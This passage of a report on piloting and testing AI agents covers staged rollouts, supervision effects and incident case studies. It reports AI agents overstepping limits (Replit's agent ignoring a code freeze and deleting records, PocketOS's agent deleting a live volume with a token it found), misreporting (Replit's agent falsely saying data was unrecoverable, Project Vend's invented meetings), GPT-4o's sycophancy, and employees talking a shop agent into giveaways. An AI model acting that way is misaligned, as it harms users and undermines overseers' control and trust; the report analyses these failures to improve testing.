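| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 1 | 150 |

A 1% fault appears almost at once. A 0.01% fault is expected once in 50 days, with a 37% chance of not appearing in that time. Extending the pilot long enough to catch such faults is rarely practical. Thirty days without a failure would still be consistent, by the formula for clean runs, with a failure rate of up to about 0.05%, or five customers a day at full release.

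The pilot's main advantage is that it limits how many customers a failure harms before someone discovers it. Small pilots are therefore most valuable for failures that go unnoticed for a while, as cascades often do. Suppose customers notice a wrong payment only when their bank statement arrives, ten days later on average. By then, a 1% fault would have harmed about 20 customers in the pilot and about 1,000 at full release. If someone noticed every failure immediately and stopped the agents, a pilot and a full release would each harm about one customer.

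The same delay can make a pilot appear free of errors. If wrong payments take ten days to surface, a company that ends its pilot after a week will probably find few or none. It can stop giving the agents new cases after a week, but it should keep tracking the old ones until the slowest known consequence would have appeared.

The two customers a day in this example bear a risk for the benefit of later customers, usually without having chosen to. So before the pilot, the company has to decide what it will tell them and what it will do for those it harms. At a minimum, it should tell them that an AI agent is handling their case and how to reach a person, even though knowing this may change how some of them behave and make the results slightly less representative.

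The company can budget for compensation as a cost of testing. If putting a case right costs $150, a 1% fault that affects about 60 cases over thirty days costs about $9,000. The company can't rely on complaints to find the people it owes, since many won't notice a silent failure. When testers discover a fault, they should search the traces for every case it could have affected and contact those customers.

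### Cascades that appear only at full volume

Some cascades can't occur in a small pilot, however long it runs. Suppose 5% of cases need manual repair, and the staff can repair 100 a day. The 2% pilot produces ten repairs a day, well within the staff's capacity. Full release produces 500, so the backlog grows by 400 a day, and after five days 2,000 customers are waiting. A customer who joins the queue then will wait about 20 days.

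The delay can then cause new errors. A customer whose address is still wrong asks again about a missing card, and the agent sends a second card to the same wrong address. Each agent works as well as it did in the pilot and would still pass the same tests.

In this example, a backlog begins once the new agents handle more than 20% of cases. If the company goes from 2% of traffic straight to all of it, it will discover the problem when the backlog is already growing by 400 repairs a day. If it pauses at 25%, there will be 125 repairs a day and the backlog will grow by only 25 a day, which leaves time to react.

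A company can also find the problem at 2% of traffic by shrinking the repair team in proportion. Two percent of the staff's capacity is two repairs a day, so eight of the ten cases would be left over on the first day. A second team can repair those eight once the testers have counted them, so that no customer has to wait because of the test. Multiplying the pilot's repair rate by the full number of cases would reveal the same problem without a smaller team or a second one, provided someone records the repairs.

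The servers that run the model also have limited capacity. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) tested four large models on their own servers at IBM. They compared public records of AI traffic with recordings they had made of real agents working on benchmark tasks. With the recordings, the optimal number of simultaneous sessions was only about half what it was with the public records, and throughput was about 60% as high. A company that used the public records to plan for 1,000 simultaneous sessions might therefore reach its servers' limit at around 500. A 2% pilot would put about 20 sessions on those servers, well below that limit. Beyond the limit, requests may time out, and agents that retry them add to the load.

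This limit is easier to find without customers. Testers can replay the recorded sessions in increasing numbers until the servers slow down. The IBM team did this before deployment and found that requests were distributed unevenly. But Gretz and colleagues consider live traffic the final benchmark, because no recording matches it completely and users keep changing what they do. They also note that recording the full content of requests generally requires customers' explicit consent, which a company could ask for when it tells them about the pilot.

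### What close supervision hides

People usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the finished system. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that this can hide coordination problems between agents, which appear only when people become less involved.

Part of the effect comes from how many cases are reviewed. Suppose the agents make an error in 5% of cases, and a reviewer checks every case in the pilot and catches 90% of the errors. Then 0.5% of customers receive a wrong result. If reviewers check only one case in ten after release, the share rises to 4.55%, about nine times as high. A company that recorded only the results its customers received would not be able to explain the increase.

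A person's help is harder to count than their corrections. At the insurer, a supervisor might notice that the first agent has left out the policy's excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and mention it to the second agent, which then calculates the right payment. The case counts as a success with no corrections, even though the handoff would have failed without her. Testers should therefore log every hint, answer and reminder that a person gives, as well as every correction. They can also copy the case into a simulation at the moment she steps in and let the agents continue without her.

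Changing one thing at a time also helps. If a company increases traffic and reduces supervision on the same day, it can't tell which change caused a new failure. It could instead keep traffic at 2% while it cuts supervision to the level it plans for full release, then add customers.

The reviewers need testing as well. According to the guidance on Mondaq, measuring how many errors they catch may be as important as measuring the agent's error rate. The guidance also distinguishes oversight in theory, where a person could stop the agent, from oversight in practice, where that person has a real chance of knowing when to stop it. Too many alerts can make reviewers ignore a valid one. Testers can plant known errors among the cases waiting for approval and count how many get through. They can start with a few dozen cases a day, then increase the number to what a reviewer will face after release.

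### Nubank: new versions at 1% of traffic

Nubank, the Brazilian bank whose simulations the previous section described, probably has the largest staged release of customer-service agents with published results. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report on five agents there in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. The bank has more than 100 million customers, but each agent handles only one kind of question, such as where a new card is.

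Nubank gives a new version 1% to 5% of traffic. Its staff track the self-service rate (the share of customers who solve their problem without human help), customer satisfaction, the share of cases passed to staff, and the error rate. They measure satisfaction by asking customers right after a support contact how willing they are to recommend the service. The bank tried ten versions of its card-delivery agent, starting each at 1% of traffic and then increasing its share.

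| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate (percentage points) | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

The gains are large, but they don't measure the benefit of staged release. The first card-delivery agent could only search for information and pass customers to staff. Later versions could look up a parcel and order a replacement card, so it isn't surprising that more customers solved their problem without staff help.

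The table's one decline, in self-service for product explanations, shows what live measurements can find. The researchers traced it to temporary failures in requests to the language model. Satisfaction rose at the same time, so anyone who tracked only satisfaction would have missed the problem.

Satisfaction scores also take a long time to reveal trouble in a small pilot. If 200 customers a day use the new version and one in ten answers the survey, the pilot collects 200 answers in ten days. The margin of error is still about plus or minus 11 points, more than twice the gain for the credit-limit agent.

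The researchers infer from these results that careful testing before release "reliably predicts production impact". Versions of the card-delivery agent with fewer failures in offline tests tended to get higher satisfaction scores from customers. But this comparison covers about ten versions of one agent, and the bank used the offline scores to exclude unpromising candidates, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

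The language models that graded the conversations were also imperfect. After the researchers improved the graders' instructions, the four graders with published accuracy agreed with the majority of three human analysts on 73% to 89% of test cases. Such graders may be good enough to compare versions that differ a lot, but they are poorly suited to detecting rare faults. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of sound cases and a fault affects 1% of all cases, a day with 200 cases will produce about ten false alarms and two real failures.

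The comparison with human experts also needs care. The experts probably get harder cases, because customers reach them after the agent has given up or passed them on. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring frustrated customers to staff.

The published measures describe conversations and leave out the information most relevant to cascades, such as how many replacement cards went to the wrong address or how often a fault at 1% led the bank to withdraw a version. But some of Nubank's design choices would limit how far errors spread. The agents make no irrevocable decisions about credit or debt on their own, and the developers require action tools to be safe to call twice, so that an agent that retries a request doesn't send two cards.

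### McDonald's and IBM: a trial that ended

An earlier pilot shows the value of keeping the old process available. McDonald's and IBM tested automated voice ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs. McDonald's ended the trial in 2024, after customers shared videos of orders the system got wrong. The company said at the time that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its restaurants' future.

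The restaurants could return to human order-takers because employees still knew the job. A company loses this option if it dismisses or reassigns the people who used to do the work as soon as a pilot looks promising. The trial is less useful for learning how errors spread, because the public record doesn't show how many mistakes came from mishearing, the menu software or confusion between neighbouring lanes. The system also belongs to an earlier generation, so the trial's end is weak evidence about current agents.

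### Project Vend: from simulation to a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, took the same task from a simulation to a real business. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and used Anthropic's chat system to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees.

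The pilot was tightly limited. It had real customers, but the suppliers were still partly simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent knowing. Andon Labs also restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money, most of all through a chain of events that began with a joke:

1. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal.
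2. Other employees wanted one too, and the agent began to offer "specialty metal items".
3. It quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes would cost.
4. It bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Vending-Bench could not have produced this loss because it calculated sales with a formula, so no customer could make an odd request or ask for a discount. In the office, employees talked the agent into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The best model's profits in Vending-Bench therefore did not show how badly an agent might do with customers who haggle.

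The simulation was a better guide to how an agent's behavior can become increasingly strange after an error. In Vending-Bench, one mistake about a delivery led an agent to try to contact the FBI. In the office, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", who didn't exist, and became suspicious of Andon Labs when someone corrected it. The next morning, it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

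The agent's notes recorded a meeting with security, also invented, at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal work. A tester who looked at the shop only on the following day might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic could not establish what caused the episode or the recovery, and a single case can't show how often either would happen.

### The second phase

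Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and research prices with a web browser. It still had to ask a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. The new agent refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Testers who measured only discounts would have counted the change as a success and missed the increase in refunds and credits, which is a good reason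 to follow cases through all the accounts.

Anthropic infers that one of the most useful changes was forcing the agent to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also suspects that the chief executive did little good because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. Both explanations are plausible, but the pilot didn't test them separately. Profit improved while the models, tools, instructions and locations were all changing and the employees were gradually tiring of asking for discounts, so the reasons for the improvement are a matter of interpretation.

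The people around the shop also prevented several failures. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. In another case, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea when a colleague pointed this out. Most shops' customers wouldn't know about the onion law, so the same agents might have signed the contract elsewhere.

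Anthropic's employees were thus more helpful than ordinary customers but also more mischievous, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased. When they lost interest in tricking the agent, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free. The results may overestimate how many such losses an ordinary office would have, but a month with people determined to trick the agent probably reveals more weaknesses than a year with polite customers.

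### A shop with human employees

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. For one of these, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and responsibility for two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders say they want to find out how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have, not to build a chain of shops.

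The larger experiment has produced failures that could not have occurred in the simulation or the office shop, which had no staff to manage. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it. Failing to apply a rule produces no error message, so a failure like this can go unnoticed for weeks. These are news reports about one shop, so they can't show how common such lapses are.

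In this pilot, employees also bear some of the risk. Andon Labs employs them directly, guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. That protects their wages from many of the agent's mistakes. But SFist reports that Luna failed to tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. The company could have put this in the job advertisement. An agent still under test may leave this out, and people who learn it only after accepting a job or placing an order have lost the chance to refuse.

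## Incident reports: what testing missed

An operator's account of an AI failure in real use can show which tests came before release, what they found and how they missed the error, but few accounts are that complete. Of the operators below, only OpenAI and Anthropic have described their testing in any detail.

### One database for development and live work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. SaaStr and Fortune (2025) report what happened:

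1. Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had assumed that development and live data were separate.
2. He declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing without his approval. The agent kept changing code, although he repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.
3. On the ninth day, some of the agent's database queries returned nothing. The agent then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.
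4. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In fact he could, and he eventually did so himself.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had acted without permission and had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of the real cause. The false answer about recovery is better understood. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. If Lemkin had believed that answer, a reversible loss might have become permanent.

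None of these accounts describes how Replit had tested the agent before release. Lemkin's nine days amounted to a pilot with no limit on permissions. The Stack quotes Masad as saying his team began separating development databases from live ones over the following weekend. A company spokesman later told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent now searches Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

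The separation still leaves one way for development changes to affect live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database, but publishing an app copies any structural changes from the development database to the live one. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost. Replit flags risky changes, requires the user's approval and offers a trial run on a temporary copy of the live system.

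### From a staging task to the rental counter

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, did have a separate staging environment, where developers try out changes before they go live. On 24 April 2026 it lost its live database anyway. Its founder described the events a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, came across mismatched login details in staging.
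2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.
4. Railway's programming interface deleted the live volume immediately, and the backups seemed to vanish with it.
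5. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of their booking.
6. Firms that had joined recently no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe went on billing them.

The repair caused the billing mismatch because it restored an old copy of the database, which no longer agreed with Stripe's current records. A test that stopped at the deletion would have missed it.

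Crane wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company later recovered all of it. Crane believed that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

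The published accounts contain little about testing. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this", without any detail of what they covered. Railway's dashboard, which people use, already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. PocketOS and Cursor had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions, which it quoted after breaking them.

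Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) attributes this change to the incident. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. An agent can still choose the wrong action, but both changes give people time to notice.

### A trial that measured approval

The fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was harder to notice than a deleted database because it looked like an improvement. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

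OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the error to training. The developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably increased the shift.

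The combined model then passed through these checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some disliked the tone |
| Live trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and launched. The trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and usage. These are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to increase, so the trial was likely to miss the same faults as the training. A trial with more users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the approval was deserved. Companies that judge a support agent by customer satisfaction right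 after a conversation run a similar risk, because an agent that promises a forbidden refund will also please the customer.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

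That last commitment is hard to evaluate because OpenAI has not published how often its expert testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they doubt half of all updates, blocking every one of those would be disruptive, and their doubts about this one are weaker evidence than they seem. A less disruptive rule would be to turn each vague doubt into a specific test before launch.

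### A typo that the support agent confirmed

In 2026 Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer about a price increase. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the price of 48 rolls was going from $66.00 to $69.50, or up about 5%. But a typo in the email gave the new quantity as 24 rolls, which would have more than doubled the price per roll.

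The customer wrote back to question the implausible figure, which simulated customers often fail to do. The company's AI agent confirmed the mistyped figure and apologised for the "unclear messaging", so the customer now had two company messages giving the same wrong number.

The company withdrew the agent when it learned of the error and said that it had found and corrected the root cause. In July, CX Foundation (2026) reported that the company was still considering what role AI should have in its customer support. In its brief statements, the company didn't explain what the root cause was, how it had tested the agent, or whether the agent could look up the actual price.

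### A small fault that a routine change enlarged

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts, and these gave worse responses. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

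Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one user could get a series of poor responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. In a business workflow, such a fault could weaken several steps of the same case, perhaps including the step meant to check the others.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault began during a repair, when engineers rewrote the code that selects each next word and removed a December 2024 workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

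Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like the usual mix of complaints. Different faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change.

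Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality checks continuously on the live systems.

A similar pattern returned in March and April 2026, when three unrelated changes to Claude Code each reached a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes were to the product, not the servers, so they don't show that the earlier remedies failed. But they suggest that the effects of overlapping changes are still hard to separate. If every trace records the version, settings and server behind each step, investigators can at least sort complaints by what the affected users had in common.

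### Whether a feasible test would have caught them

The table sorts the cases by why testing missed the fault. Its last two columns are judgements made in hindsight. Anyone who knows how a system failed can design a test for that failure, but the developers would have had to choose that test from among many others.

| Case | Why testing missed it | Feasible test | Would it have shown the fault? |
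|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No separation from live systems | Try to change live data from a development session | Almost certainly |
| PocketOS | No separation from live systems | Check what each token within the agent's reach can do | Very likely |
| GPT-4o | Wrong measure | Describe bad plans to both versions and count endorsements | Probably |
| Who Gives A Crap | Unknown | Plant a wrong price in an email and ask the agent about it | Probably |
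| Anthropic's routing, from 5 August | Too small a share of traffic | Record which server handles each request | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's routing, from 29 August | A later change to a tested system | Repeat that check after the change | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's compiler bug | A later change to a tested system | Rerun tests on every model and hardware setup | Doubtful |

The tests for separation take little effort and don't require a language model. For Replit, a more elaborate simulation might have been less informative. With a properly isolated copy of the database, testers would have seen the agent delete the copy, but they wouldn't have learned that real users had no such protection. The agent's part in the failure would have been harder to find, because Lemkin had worked with it for more than 100 hours before the deletion, and a few short test sessions could easily have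 gone well. Testers would have had to make database queries return nothing during a freeze, repeat this many times, and compare the database before and after each run.

A simulation of the GPT-4o update would have needed to test deliberately for excessive agreement. Language models playing ordinary, polite users might have responded well to the flattery too, and a model grading the conversations might have scored it highly. Testers can avoid part of this problem by using a fixed set of bad plans that they know in advance the model shouldn't endorse. OpenAI was already researching related behaviour, such as mirroring users' emotions, but had not made that research part of its release process.

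Testers' chance of catching Anthropic's routing fault depends greatly on what they count. Suppose a model completes 80% of test tasks normally and 70% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall success falls by only 0.08 percentage points. Testers would need about 4 million tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a standard statistical test. If 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 10,000 with each version. But if they recorded which server handled each request, 373 requests would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one misrouted, even at the 0.8% rate.

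I think testing was least likely to catch the compiler bug, because it appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 even after they knew about it.

### What case reports leave out

Companies rarely publish reports of cascades they caught in testing, so incident reports can't show how often testing works. Suppose one company's systems contain 1,000 serious errors and its tests catch 99% of them. Another company's systems contain 20, and its tests catch half. Ten errors reach customers in each case, so their public records look the same.

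Near misses usually become public by accident. A consultant told IT Brew about an agent that filed job-completion forms at a cleaning company. He had realised that it might overwrite correct records and so affect payouts, and he added a holding area where an employee can undo the change. This would probably have stayed private if a reporter hadn't asked about reversible mistakes.

Of the failures that reach customers, dramatic ones attract the most attention. Crane's database disappeared in nine seconds, and he posted about it publicly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, links to press articles based on his post. An agent that overcharges a few customers by $3 a month is much less likely to appear there, although slow, silent errors like this may be more common in business.

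Incident records can also be out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which was the situation when Crane wrote. Anyone counting permanent losses from such summaries would include one that Railway says it later reversed.

Operators also have an interest in how outsiders explain a failure. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted software changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how many of the outages AI contributed to.

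Even an honest and detailed incident report describes only one course of events. Nobody has published a rerun of the PocketOS task with a restricted token, for example, that shows whether the agent would have stopped, asked for help or found another way to delete the volume. Operators could make their reports more useful by including such reruns and the number of serious errors each stage of testing caught before release.
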